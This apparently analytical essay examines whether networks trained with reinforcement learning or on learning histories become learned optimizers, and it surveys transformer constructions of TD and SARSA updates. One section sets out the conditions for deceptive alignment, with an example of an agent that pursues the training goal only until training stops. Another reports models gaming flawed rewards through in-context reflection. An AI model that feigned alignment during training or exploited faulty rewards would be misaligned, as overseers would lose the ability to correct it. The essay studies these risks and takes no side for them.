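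In one of the settings that Wang and colleagues used, one arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the player doesn't know which is which. A player that ignores its rewards expects 50 from 100 pulls. A player that looks only at the first pull, then stays with that arm for good after a win or switches for good after a loss, ends up on the better arm three times out of four and expects 0.5 + 99 × 0.625, or about 62. A player that knew the better arm from the start would expect 75. Training on reward therefore favours even this crude use of experience over none, and each refinement earns a little more.

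Shah objected to treating the result as important news, though not to calling it a learned learning algorithm. If "mesa-optimization" means that the weights encode a search, he thought the paper offered roughly zero evidence of it, because a good policy can behave the same way with or without a search. If it means only that a trained policy learns without gradient descent, he could not see how an intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning could fail to learn this way. Hubinger also thought the result gave no evidence about models' internal structure.

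Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper by Hubinger and his co-authors, which called these two systems the closest existing thing to mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, since a system can be the best available candidate even if nobody knows whether it qualifies. Scholl also asked why experienced machine learning researchers had been surprised if the theory was so basic. Shah admitted that he didn't know, and that their surprise counted against his claim that the result would be obvious to people in the field.

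Scholl's best counterexample to the charge that the evidence was purely behavioural was a planning test called the two-step task. In this task, a first choice usually leads to one of two situations and occasionally to the other, and the chance of a reward depends on the situation. After a reward that follows an unusual transition, an agent that plans with a model of the task should switch to the other first choice, because that choice leads to the rewarded situation more often. An agent that only repeats whatever came before a reward will make the same choice again. The trained network behaved like the planner, which sounded to Scholl like a description of search. But Wang and Kurth-Nelson acknowledge in their supplement that agents without any planning can produce the same pattern, as Akam and co-authors had shown. One way is to infer which situation is currently more likely to be rewarded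 and keep a separate set of learned values for each case.

Shah was more convincing about the evidence, but his position does little to reduce the worry. If memory, reinforcement learning and varied tasks predictably produce a network that learns as it acts, as he argues, developers will get one whether or not they have it in mind, because they will combine these ingredients anyway to build capable agents. Scholl and Shah largely agreed on that forecast but disagreed about whether a bandit experiment should make anyone more confident in it.

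"Unasked" has two meanings in this dispute. A learner can arise without the designers intending it, or without the training objective favoring it, in which case a network without the learner would have scored just as well. Hubinger and colleagues' theory needs only the first, since in their account gradient descent selects a learned optimizer because it performs well. If Botvinick's recollection is right, his group didn't intend its first network to become a learner, but the training objective rewarded it for doing so from the start.

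### What each method pays for

RL², AD and DPT all produce networks that improve in context, but they train for different things.

| Method | What lowers the loss or raises the reward | Does training show the network a learner? |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | More total reward over several episodes | No |
| AD | Predicting the next action of an agent in training | Yes |
| DPT | Predicting the optimal action from a record of interactions | Not necessarily |

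RL² can show that a learner arises without demonstrations, but not that one arises without an incentive. Its training also directly rewards giving up reward in early episodes to gain more in later ones. One participant in the 2022 discussion associated inner misalignment with this kind of trade, and did not think AD was evidence of it. In RL², such a trade would not be evidence of misalignment either, because the designers trained for it.

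Algorithm distillation (AD) trains a network to predict a learner's actions from records of it learning. Finding a learner in the trained network is therefore weak evidence that one would arise without that objective and data. The experiment can still show what kind of procedure a transformer learns, how compact it is and how widely it works, none of which the designers specified.

Lee and colleagues' DPT is the exception, because it explores even though its training never rewards exploration. Sampling from its predictions works much like posterior sampling, so exploration is a by-product of accurate prediction under uncertainty. This is a modest example of useful behaviour that was not in the training objective, but the researchers had good reason to expect it, and it needs no internal search.

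### Language models with rewards in the prompt

A large language model comes closer to the unasked case. It is trained mainly to predict text, and nobody chose that text to teach it trial and error. AD and DPT show in-context reinforcement learning in transformers that were explicitly trained for it, so Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can large language models explore in-context?* whether language models can explore without such training.

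In this set-up, a language model plays a bandit. Each prompt describes the problem and gives the history of choices and results so far, and the model picks the next arm. Its weights stay the same throughout. A bandit is a good test because it isolates the trade-off between trying uncertain arms and using the one that looks best.

A player can read the rewards correctly and still fail such a test. Suppose the two arms pay 75% and 25% of the time, and the player tries each once and then always picks the one with the higher average. One time in sixteen, the better arm fails on its first pull and the worse one pays. The better arm's average then stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the player never goes back to the better arm. A language model that plays this way will look competent in many runs and fail completely in some, and a short test or an average over a few runs may not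 reveal the failures.

*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports that on bandit benchmarks, prompting is sometimes enough for exploration, but in other cases the model needs explicit bandit structure. This difference affects how much of the exploration can be attributed to the network. If the experimenters replace the raw history with a table of pulls and average rewards for each arm, they have done the bookkeeping, which is a large part of what UCB does, and the model only has to choose sensibly from the table. If they also add a bonus for rarely tried arms, almost nothing is left for the model to learn.

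The evidence for improvement from reward is more positive than that for systematic exploration. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea et al., 2025) states its conclusion in its title, and a 2026 study of language models by Song and co-authors points the same way. So in-context improvement no longer seems to require a transformer trained on the records of reinforcement learning agents. It is harder to say whether this ability arose unasked, for two reasons.

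Written text contains many records of people learning, such as forum threads in which someone tries one fix after another until a program works, annotated games by improving chess players, and laboratory reports. It also includes textbooks that explain bandit algorithms such as UCB and Thompson sampling. Training on such text rewards a model for anticipating how people respond to failure, much as a model trained by algorithm distillation has to anticipate how a source agent will improve. A model trained on text could also recognize a bandit problem from its description and apply an algorithm it has read about. Both abilities would be forms of imitation, even if impressive ones.

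If text contains enough learning, language models are also trained on learners. AD would then be more relevant to them than the 2022 replies implied, because those who said that AD only shows what happens when you train on learners were contrasting it with models trained for other purposes, and language models were the obvious example. AD would suggest that language models can acquire learning procedures from their data, but not that they invent optimizers with goals unrelated to that data.

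The other difficulty is that most language models in use have had further training after learning to predict text. If developers reward a model for solving problems over many steps, and it can see the results of its earlier attempts, trying something else after a failure will raise its reward. Such a model is closer to RL² than to a pure text predictor. Fine-tuning a language model on records of a bandit algorithm would be AD with a larger network. To learn whether optimization arose spontaneously, researchers would have to test the same model before and after this extra training, rather than only the finished product. Reports of signals resembling temporal-difference errors inside language models raise the same question about where the signals came from.

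### What would count as spontaneous

Under a strict standard, an optimizer arises unasked only if a network learns from reward even though this ability did nothing to lower its training loss. We should not expect that often, because gradient descent is unlikely to build or keep machinery that never helps. More realistically, an ability that training builds for one purpose could turn out to serve another. For example, training a model to predict text reinforces its ability to pick up patterns in its context, and the same ability might pick up which actions tend to come before high scores.

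Researchers could test whether optimizers arise unasked by training a model on text without records of trial and error or explanations of learning algorithms. They would then give the model tasks with arbitrary actions and scores, so that it could not rely on knowing what a good answer looks like. Removing that text is practical for a small model trained on synthetic data, but very hard for one trained on much of the internet.

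The prompt would need controls. If the earlier attempts appear in order from worst to best, a model may just continue the trend, as the transformers trained on Zisman and colleagues' noise schedules seem partly to have done. Shuffling the attempts removes the trend. If the model is using the scores, assigning them to the wrong attempts should then stop the improvement. Stating in the prompt that low scores are now better should reverse the preferences of a model that pursues the stated goal, but not those of one that merely copies whatever appears next to a large number.

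## Whether a learned learning rule is an optimizer with a goal

Even if researchers found a complete learning rule inside AD's transformer, they could still disagree about whether it was a mesa-optimizer, because the term has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, which Hubinger and colleagues use, the network must search through candidates and score them against an objective it represents internally. In the wide sense, any process that reliably steers towards some outcome counts. AD's rising returns are strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer in the wide sense, but little evidence of one in the narrow sense.

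### Search and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) proposes dividing optimization into two kinds, selection and control. A selection process generates candidates, evaluates them and outputs the best, so failed attempts only waste time. Gradient descent on a network's weights works roughly like this. A control process has only one run, and every action affects the outcome. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which senses the target's position and corrects its course by a formula, without comparing possible flight paths. A chess program does both, because it searches through possible moves to play one actual game well.

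Demski counts the bandit as a control problem because each pull yields a real payout as well as information, even though pulling an arm doesn't change its future payouts. The other tasks that Laskin and colleagues gave AD are control problems too. But this classification describes the tasks, and a network could solve them with or without an internal search.

He objected that the 2019 definition leaves out powerful controllers. A plant, for example, achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, apparently without representing a target. He thought systems become agent-like before they start to search. But he also saw a reason to distinguish controllers from systems that search, because a controller without search might be severely misaligned but would not plan a betrayal.

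In the AXRP interview, Hubinger gave a further reason for the narrow definition. Several networks can be equally accurate, and which one gradient descent finds depends on their internals, such as how simple they are. Estimating how often training produces optimizers therefore requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. He also argued that search is a fairly simple procedure that generalizes well, so training may favour it. This is a good reason to study search, but not to worry only about search. In a footnote to their paper, Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that concern them.

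A definition by effects has its own trouble, which a calculation for Dark Room brings out. Demski starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Put the goal two squares up and two squares right of the start. With five actions and 20 steps, there are 5²⁰ possible action sequences, about 95 trillion. Only six of them earn the maximum return, because the agent has to take one of the six shortest paths and then stay put for 16 steps. Hitting that target is worth

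log₂(5²⁰ / 6) ≈ 44 bits

Once Marks's rule has found the goal, it achieves this in every episode just by remembering a square. If we count squares instead of action sequences, the same result is one in 81, or about 6 bits. Demski points out that a controller takes only one path, so the observer has to supply the alternatives. Here, the choice of alternatives changes the number of bits sevenfold.

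### When the objective is built in

Alignment researchers debated the narrow definition in more detail when discussing a different kind of transformer. In 2022, von Oswald and co-authors argued that small transformers trained on regression problems fit the examples in their context using something close to gradient descent. Some readers on LessWrong took this as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice, because gradient descent is an optimization algorithm and the squared error of the fit looks like its objective.

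One commenter replied that the network doesn't represent this objective anywhere. Take a model that predicts w·x when the right answer is y. A gradient step on half the squared error, with step size η, changes w by

η (y − w·x) x

A layer can compute this formula without containing a description of squared error or a method for differentiating functions. To make the layer reduce absolute error instead, we would have to replace the formula with η times x times the sign of (y − w·x). The commenter thought that if a fixed formula like this makes a network an optimizer, then every program is one, because for any program we can invent a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does.

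The commenter's test is whether the process could be retargeted to a different objective. The original poster found this sensible but asked how much flexibility it takes, and whether it would be enough if the prompt could switch the network between three measures of error, or if someone had to change one parameter by hand. There may be no sharp boundary, as with most terms in this field.

Another participant accepted the label but thought it mattered less than it seemed to. These transformers optimize how well an internal representation fits the data in their context. They are not consequentialists, because they don't choose their outputs by predicting the effects on the world. Someone else objected that ordinary gradient descent isn't a power-seeking consequentialist either, yet everybody calls it an optimizer. It seems best to accept both points and say that the regression transformers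 may be optimizers, but that most of the reasons for fearing optimizers don't apply to them.

### Four things AD might have learned

The same questions apply to AD. Its learned procedure could be Marks's rule of returning to the rewarded place, or Bayesian filtering, which keeps a probability for each possible task and updates it after every step. It could also be a value update based on the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value estimate of the next state, minus the estimate for the current one. If the current state has an estimate of 0.2 and the next one 0.6, with no reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the TD error is 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34. With a learning rate of one half, the current estimate rises to 0.37. Finally, the procedure could be tree search, which uses a model of the room to simulate sequences of moves and compares where they lead.

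| Procedure | Does it search over candidates scored by an objective? | Does it steer by feedback? | Where it can be pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the rewarded place | No | Yes | One or two fixed places |
| Bayesian filtering over tasks | No, unless it also plans | Yes, once it has a rule for acting | Any task in its prior |
| TD-style value update | Only in choosing the action with the highest value | Yes | Any reward tied to states it can tell apart |
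| Tree search | Yes | Yes, when it acts on the result | Any outcome its model can predict and score |

Every row passes the wide test, so calling AD an optimizer in that sense adds little to observing that its returns rise. Only tree search clearly passes the narrow test. Liang and Lai prove that a simplified transformer trained to mimic a teacher can converge to a TD-style update if it starts close enough to the solution. Their result makes the third row a realistic candidate, but it would not settle whether AD searches.

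The TD row is hard to classify under the narrow definition. Read literally, the definition says that an agent searches five candidates using an explicit score when it looks up a value for each of its five actions and takes the highest. UCB does the same with ten arms. But an image classifier also scores every label and outputs the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such networks are not in general performing optimization. Picking the top item from a short fixed list therefore can't be enough. They do not say how many candidates a system must generate, or how much work it must do to evaluate them, to qualify.

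A Bayesian filter compares hypotheses by how well they fit the data. This resembles a search, but over descriptions of the task instead of over actions, which makes the filter similar to the regression transformers. Demski used weather to show how gradually prediction can turn into learning. A model of weather in which rain tends to continue will predict more rain after a wet day, which already looks like learning from one example. If the patterns also change over time, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes comes in long streaks, a good predictor has to adapt to the current pattern. At some point, a general procedure for adapting may be simpler than a collection of separate patterns. Demski didn't know whether the reinforcement learning examples had reached that point.

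The last column is probably the most useful for comparing the procedures. A TD update takes the reward as an input, so with enough experience it will adapt to a reward in a new place without any change to the formula. In this respect it is more flexible than the regression layer, whose measure of error is fixed. The return rule will also go to a new square, but it can't represent the goal "visit these two squares alternately". We would learn more about AD by finding out which rewards can redirect it than by agreeing on a definition.

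### What the distilled learner is after

If the transformer contains a procedure that steers towards reward, the transformer may have reward as its goal, or it may only be reproducing what a learner at that stage of learning would do.

The loss does not favor high rewards. If we swapped the reward labels in the recorded Dark Room histories, writing 0 for 1 and 1 for 0, the recorded actions would stay the same, because the source agents trained on the true rewards. The histories would contain the same information, so an ideal predictor could reach the same loss. But the resulting model would go to the goal square, now the only one marked 0, and stay there. The same holds for any relabelling that keeps different rewards different. By contrast, if we made the swap for RL², which trains on the reward itself, the network would learn to avoid the goal.

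So any tendency of AD's transformer to pursue a reward of 1 comes from the source agents, which happened to seek it. But the trained network could still contain a process that pursues reward, even though reward was not part of its own training objective. Predicting a reward-seeker may require working out what earns reward, just as predicting a good chess player's moves may require working out which moves are good.

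In Lee and colleagues' comparison, AD played worse than DPT after the same record of random moves. This points towards imitation, because a pure reward-seeker that had identified the goal would play as well as it could. But AD may instead have been worse at identifying the goal from the record.

A test that distinguishes a reward-seeker from an imitator is hard to design. Suppose the rewards are reversed for a model that has trained normally, so that the goal gives 0 and every other square gives 1. A reward-seeker could stay where it was, because almost every square gives a reward. An imitator would also stay put, because it would see reward at nearly every step, which in training happened only to experts sitting on the goal. Using −1 for the goal wouldn't work well either, because the transformer has never seen a negative reward and its reaction to an unfamiliar input would be weak evidence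 about its aims. The reversed bandit of Laskin and colleagues doesn't test this, because a reward still meant the same thing as in training.

A better test would make familiar rewards conflict with the usual goal. The room could contain two special squares, one that gives a reward on every visit and one that gives a reward on half of them. A learner that pursues reward should end up on the reliable square even if it found the other one first. A learner that simply returns to rewarded places would stay on the first square it found, at least while that square still gave occasional rewards. An imitator's behaviour would depend on how its source agents handled unreliable rewards, which the experimenters could vary. They could train one model on agents that switch to the better square and another on agents that never switch. If each model copied its own source, imitation would be the better description.

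A record of a learner that plays badly and never improves could also distinguish a reward-seeker from an imitator. If the agent in the record crossed the goal in every episode but always walked off again, a reward-seeker reading it would go to the goal and stay, while an imitator should do roughly what the agent did. AD improved on the nearly random prompts that Laskin and colleagues gave it, but an imitator would have done so too, because the prompts came from real learning histories, in which poor play eventually gives way to better play.

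The bandit experiment in the AD paper may contain a mismatch between objectives, but in RL² rather than AD. RL² may have failed on the reversed bandit because it had learned to prefer odd arms, much like the agent in the mazes that learned to seek red things. To show this, one would have to see it keep choosing odd arms competently when they gave no reward. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger distinguished between a model that navigates skilfully to the wrong place and one that is merely lost, and scores alone don't show which of these has happened.

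### Flipped rewards in language models

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the reversed-reward test on language models. Each prompt contained up to ten of the model's earlier attempts at a task, with either the true rewards, flipped rewards that made the worst attempts look best, random rewards or no rewards. On two coding benchmarks, the reward was the share of unit tests passed. A third benchmark, ScienceWorld, is a text game about simple science experiments.

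In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B did better when it could see its earlier attempts than when it started afresh each time. The benefit was about the same whether the rewards were true, flipped, random or missing, though the model did slightly worse with flipped rewards on the coding tasks. A system that was maximizing the reward in its prompt should have got worse when the reward was flipped.

This is good evidence that the number was not the model's objective. It is weaker evidence that the model had no objective, because the coding prompt was a request for a working program, and a sensible programmer who sees that a program is wrong will ignore a false test score. The ScienceWorld result is stronger evidence, because its prompt included an explicit instruction to imitate high-return behaviour.

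Kwon and colleagues also kept the earlier attempts the same and changed only their reward labels, for six models and 360 combinations of model and problem. Earlier attempts with true rewards improved the result in 147 combinations, but true rewards beat both random and flipped ones in only 14 of those. If the labels had no effect and ties never happened, true rewards would still come first about a third of the time, so ties must have been common. The classification counts ties as evidence that rewards don't matter, but they probably occurred because a model often solves a short programming problem equally well under all three conditions.

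The measurements of copying are more informative. Including the worst attempt in the prompt without a reward raised the log-probability of reproducing it by 0.416 per token. The increase was 0.360 with its true low reward attached and 0.474 with a false high reward. So the rewards changed copying in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. The paper puts the effect of the reward at about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt, but this compares each label with no label. The difference between a low and a high label is 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. Position in the prompt mattered more than the reward. The model reproduced the best attempt in 3.0% of its answers. This fell to 1.6% when the attempt was labeled the worst, and rose to 13.2% when it came last in the prompt with its true reward.

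Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Reward Is Enough*. In their experiments, language models improved as their prompts filled with answers and scores, and did worse when the scores were missing. They apply what they call a "duck test", reasoning that a process that looks and behaves like reinforcement learning probably is reinforcement learning. But removing the scores shows only that a model uses them, and flipping them is a way to test what it uses them for. In one version of their method, the instructions also alternated between asking for an answer unlike all earlier ones and asking for the best answer based on those with the highest rewards. Because the prompt told the model when to explore and to aim for a high score, a good result there is weaker evidence of goals inside the network.

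Neither paper's results apply directly to AD. A language model can often evaluate its own attempts, but in Dark Room the reward is the only information about the goal, so random rewards would send AD to random squares. Kwon and colleagues note that models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning may respond to rewards differently.

Pursuing a score too faithfully is also a danger. McKee-Reid and co-authors reported in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models could learn to game flawed tasks by trying repeatedly and reflecting on the feedback, with no change to their weights. These models wrote down their reflections, which Kwon and colleagues did not allow in their main experiments. When Kwon's group replaced the raw attempts with written summaries, the model largely stopped copying earlier attempts. A language model that barely responds to numerical scores alone may therefore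 still exploit a faulty reward once it has reasoned about how the reward works.

### From a learned optimizer to deception

The safety argument requires a learned optimizer whose objective differs from the one it was trained on. For deception, the optimizer must also hide the difference for as long as that is useful. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deception. The system's objective must extend across changes to its weights. The system must understand that training selects it for some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of being changed to end at some point.

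The paper illustrates this with a three-by-three grid and five episodes, where training can change the agent after each of the first two episodes but not later. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. The second plan requires the agent to know when training ends and to care about what happens afterwards.

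As far as anyone can tell, AD meets none of the three conditions. During training, the transformer only assigns probabilities to actions that other agents have already taken. Its outputs don't affect any environment, so it can't give up something now for something later. The histories contain coordinates, moves and rewards, but no information about the loss or about a network being trained. The transformer's weights no longer change at test time.

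AD does give the network memory across episodes, which Hubinger and colleagues suggest could let a deceptive system work out the training objective faster than training corrects its goals. But this memory holds information from past episodes, which doesn't mean the network has a goal that extends to future ones. RL² comes closer to producing such a goal because its training rewards sacrifices in one episode for gains in the next, though only within a trial on the same task.

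AD is stronger evidence for the earlier steps in the argument. It supports the claim that training can produce a procedure that adapts towards an outcome, at least in the wide sense. It offers little evidence about whether that procedure's objective can differ from the training objective, since the mismatch it might contain is one its designers wanted.

Sceptics can point out that most functions are safe to optimize, and that the danger comes from systems that model the world and choose actions for their consequences. Finding a rule that remembers a square, or even a complete TD update, doesn't tell us how often training produces such systems. The participant who described the regression transformers as optimizing goodness of fit made this point too, but thought the result was still useful because it removes the objection that a network is unlikely to learn any internal optimization. It leaves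 open whether training favours optimizers that choose actions for their consequences.

The other side argues that harm doesn't require search. One example from the forum is an agent that learns to land a spacecraft in a simulator where the landing pad is always red. It may have only rules about which thruster to fire depending on where the red ground is. If the red ground were somewhere other than the landing pad, it would fly there and land skilfully. Demski argued in 2020 that a learned learning rule is more worrying than a fixed collection of rules, because it can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour nobody has seen before. A commenter answered that most reinforcement learning algorithms look like a thermostat on top of a model anyway, and that Demski was underestimating "deep thermostats".

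The sceptics seem right that AD provides almost no evidence about deception. But even a learned learning rule with a harmless goal causes a practical problem, because the system's behaviour no longer depends on its weights alone. AD's transformer gets little reward in its first episode in a new room and far more hundreds of episodes later, with the same weights. A safety test that started with an empty context and stopped after one episode would miss nearly everything the model can do.

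## Whether a transformer's layers can carry out reinforcement learning updates

AD's transformer may have learned a TD-style value update, but only if three conditions hold. Some setting of the weights must make a transformer's layers compute the update, training must be able to find that setting, and AD's training in particular must find it even though its only objective is to predict actions. Theorists have shown that suitable weights exist for several reinforcement learning algorithms. They have also trained small models that reached such weights, though mostly with inputs and training targets that make the task much easier than in AD.

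### Gradient descent as attention

The theory began with regression. Take a linear model that predicts w·x, and N examples with inputs x_i and correct answers y_i. One gradient step on half the squared error changes the model's prediction for a new input x by

(η/N) Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)(x_i·x)

where η is the step size. Each example contributes its current error, multiplied by the similarity between its input and the new one. Attention computes sums of this form. It scores each position in the context against the current one, multiplies the content of each position by its score, and adds up the results. In the construction of von Oswald and co-authors, the scores are the products x_i·x, the contents are the errors, and another matrix supplies the factor η/N. Their layer uses linear attention, which takes the scores as they are. Standard attention first applies the softmax function, which makes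 the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1.

Transformers can represent many algorithms, so the existence of these weights is little evidence of what training will find. Ahn and co-authors took up that question in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). According to Liang and Lai, Ahn's group and another group proved that the best possible single layer of linear attention for linear regression performs exactly one gradient step, rescaled by different amounts in different directions. Zhang and co-authors then proved that an idealized version of training reaches this solution.

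Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that these results describe real language models. The supporting experiments train and test a network on sequences of inputs and answers from the same family of regression problems, whereas language models train on ordinary text. The constructed weights also look odd. They include a factor, η/N, that depends on the number of examples, and nobody explains how a network would arrive at it. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices would have to be zero, but Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries in the real model. A gradient step over a whole batch also gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA-7B's predictions on a news-classification task changed with the order of the eight examples in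 its prompt.

The argument from order is the best of these, although it rules out only methods that treat the examples as a single batch. The argument from zeros is weaker, because the same computation in rotated coordinates would have few zeros. AD's transformer is trained on one family of tasks in a fixed format, which makes it closer to the models in the regression experiments than to a language model, so Shen and colleagues' doubts about training data apply less to it.

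### Estimating values layer by layer

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to reinforcement learning in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They studied policy evaluation, in which the policy is fixed and the network only estimates the value of a state, meaning the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from that state. Each state is described by a feature vector φ, and its estimated value is w·φ, where w is a vector of weights.

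Their prompt has one column for each recorded transition, containing the features φ of the state, the discounted features γφ′ of the next state, and the reward r. A last column contains the features of the state to evaluate, with zeros below. The layers leave the features alone and change only the bottom entry of each column. For a transition, this entry starts as r. After the first layer, it is

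r + γ w_1·φ′ − w_1·φ

which is the TD error under the value weights w_1 that one TD update would produce from a start at zero. After the second layer it is the error under w_2, and so on. The same operations turn the bottom entry of the last column into −w·φ, so reversing its sign gives the value estimate. Fifteen layers carry out 15 TD updates on the whole record. The vector w itself never appears in the network, only the errors and estimates that follow from it.

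With other settings, the same kind of network can run TD(λ), which passes credit back over several steps at once, and two further methods of policy evaluation. To find out which of these methods training would produce, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 4,000 random variants of Boyan's chain, a standard small test problem. They left every entry of the attention matrices free to change, and the loss only required good value estimates. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned matrices closely matched the TD construction apart from an overall scale. The network could also have learned the residual gradient method, but it consistently learned TD.

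This is better evidence than AD that a learning rule can appear without a learner in the training data, because the training set contained no TD updates. Training still strongly rewarded finding one, which was Rohin Shah's point about the 2016 experiments. Wang and colleagues also made the update much easier to find by placing each state next to its already discounted successor in the prompt and using a network that can do little besides multiply and add these entries.

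Task variety also mattered, since TD did not emerge if the transition probabilities or the features stayed the same in every task. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues predicts this pattern, which resembles AD's failure to learn in context from a handful of Dark Key-to-Door tasks.

Wang and colleagues' proof about training is more limited than their experiment. They proved that, for a single layer and averaged updates, training never leaves a certain set of weight settings once it has entered. They did not prove that training enters the set, and some settings in the set do not implement TD.

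### One SARSA step

Policy evaluation leaves out the choice of actions. Liang and Lai added it with SARSA, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate using the next action the agent actually takes. The features φ now describe a state and an action together. For n recorded steps, the update is

w_new = w + (α/n) Σ_i δ_i φ_i, with δ_i = r_{i+1} + γ w·φ_{i+1} − w·φ_i

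where α is the step size and δ_i is the TD error.

The network is a single layer of linear attention with two matrices. P determines the attention scores, and V determines what the layer writes. The prompt again has a column for every transition, but its last column now contains the number 1 followed by the current value weights w. Only one block of each matrix affects the output.

In an example transition, the first state-action pair has features (1, 0) and the next has features (0, 1). The weights are (0, 0.5), the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1.

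| Stage | What the layer computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transition column | Features, discounted next features, reward | (1, 0, 0, 0.9, 1) |
| Weights column | The number 1, then w | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| Upper-right block of P | Rearranges the weights column into (−w, w, 1) | (0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) |
| Attention score | Multiplies this by the transition column, entry by entry, and adds up | 0.45 + 1 = 1.45 |
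| Lower-left block of V | Picks out the current features, times α | (0.1, 0) |
| New weights | w plus the score times that vector | (0.145, 0.5) |

The attention score is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The block of P computes this error, and the block of V converts it into a change in the weights. The result is exact. When there are more transitions, the layer averages their contributions.

The agent now values its first action at 0.145 instead of 0. Code outside the transformer does the rest. It uses the new weights to choose each action, usually the one with the highest value, then collects another 20 steps and builds the next prompt. Any comparison between actions, which might matter for whether the system counts as an optimizer, happens in that code.

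Liang and Lai also constructed weights for actor-critic methods, the family to which A3C belongs. These methods use two sets of weights, one for a critic that estimates values and one for an actor that determines the probability of each action. The critic's update uses the TD error as before. The actor's update multiplies the same error by the score function, a vector that gives the direction to change the actor's weights to make the chosen action more likely. A single attention layer can perform both updates because they use the same attention scores and differ only in what the layer outputs.

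However, Liang and Lai's prompt already contains the computed score function, which depends on the features of every available action, not just the chosen one. When they supplied only the chosen action's features, the trained network still learned the critic's update exactly, but not the actor's. Its average return on new tasks stopped at about 0.32, even after 15,000 training tasks, compared with 0.39 for the true algorithm.

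### Whether training finds the SARSA weights

Liang and Lai trained their network to reproduce the SARSA update. At every step, they computed the true update and adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference between that update and the network's output. The correct solutions form a curve, because multiplying P by any nonzero number and dividing V by the same number leaves the output unchanged. They proved that if the weights start close enough to a correct solution, they converge to a point on this curve and the loss falls exponentially.

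The proof treats gradient descent as a continuous flow rather than a series of discrete steps, and it needs sufficiently varied training tasks. Features, rewards and value weights must be bounded. The value weights in the prompts must vary in every direction, and so must the transitions and the updates they require. The need for varied updates favours short runs on many tasks, because the average update shrinks towards zero as the teacher finishes learning a task. Errors in P also must not cancel errors in V too well. Liang and Lai measure this cancellation with a number ρ, which must be below 1 and which they estimated at 0.885 for their random tasks. Their estimates also met the other conditions.

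With these estimates and 36 features between −1 and 1, as in the experiments, the theorem's formula defines "close enough" as a distance of at most about 0.00002. Training started from random weights more than 4 away from the nearest correct solution. The theorem therefore explains why a correct solution is stable, but not why training reached one.

In practice, training did reach the construction. The tasks had nine states and four actions, with random transition probabilities and rewards. Liang and Lai compared the working blocks of P and V with the construction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices match apart from scale. They also measured the return on 100 new tasks after 100 updates.

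| Training tasks | Similarity of P | Similarity of V | Return, transformer | Return, SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.411 | 0.856 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The actor-critic network also matched its teacher after 5,000 tasks, both with a return of 0.39. Training recovered the SARSA blocks almost perfectly after 10,000 tasks from a family that involves driving an underpowered car up a hill. Position and speed vary continuously in these tasks.

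These networks are so small that we can read their matrices directly and be confident about what they compute. This is much firmer evidence than rising returns. But the design made the solution easier to find. Liang and Lai started at zero every block that the construction doesn't need and proved that training leaves those blocks at zero, so training only had to learn the two blocks that the construction does need.

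### Softmax attention

Laskin and colleagues, like almost everyone who uses transformers, did not use a single layer of linear attention. Liang and Lai therefore repeated the SARSA experiment with other kinds of attention. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero. Two ReLU heads (two sets of attention matrices in parallel) can reproduce linear attention, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. A softmax head can only approximate the update.

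| Attention | Return on new tasks after 5,000 training tasks |
|---|---|
| Linear, one head | 0.404 |
| ReLU, one head | 0.219 |
| ReLU, two heads | 0.402 |
| Softmax, one head | 0.110 |
| Softmax, two heads | 0.136 |
| SARSA itself | 0.403 |

Softmax did badly even though the network was trained on the correct update at every step. Correct training targets are therefore not enough if the architecture can't express the update. These were single layers, though, and a deeper network with more heads might come much closer.

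Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, took a different approach and looked for an update that softmax attention computes naturally. They call it weighted softmax TD. To revise its estimate for a state s, the network adds up the TD errors of all recorded transitions, giving each a weight K that depends on how similar its starting state is to s:

v_new(s) = v(s) + Σ_k K(s_k, s) δ_k

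The weights K are softmax scores, so they add up to 1. Each column of the prompt has two extra entries, one for the current estimate of the state's value and one for the discounted estimate of the next state's value. The layer computes the TD error by adding the reward to the second entry and subtracting the first. Attention then distributes the errors among similar states. A second head, or a shift of one column, copies each new estimate to the previous transition's second entry.

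The estimates approach the true values as the network gets deeper and the record longer, provided that attention is concentrated enough. On average, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, more than (1 + γ)/2 of a state's attention must go to visits to that same state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is more than 95%. The network then learns almost nothing about one state from another, so the theorem covers a case close to keeping a separate table entry for every state. The theorem also assumes that the record includes every state. The attention condition is sufficient but not necessary, so softmax networks may work well without it.

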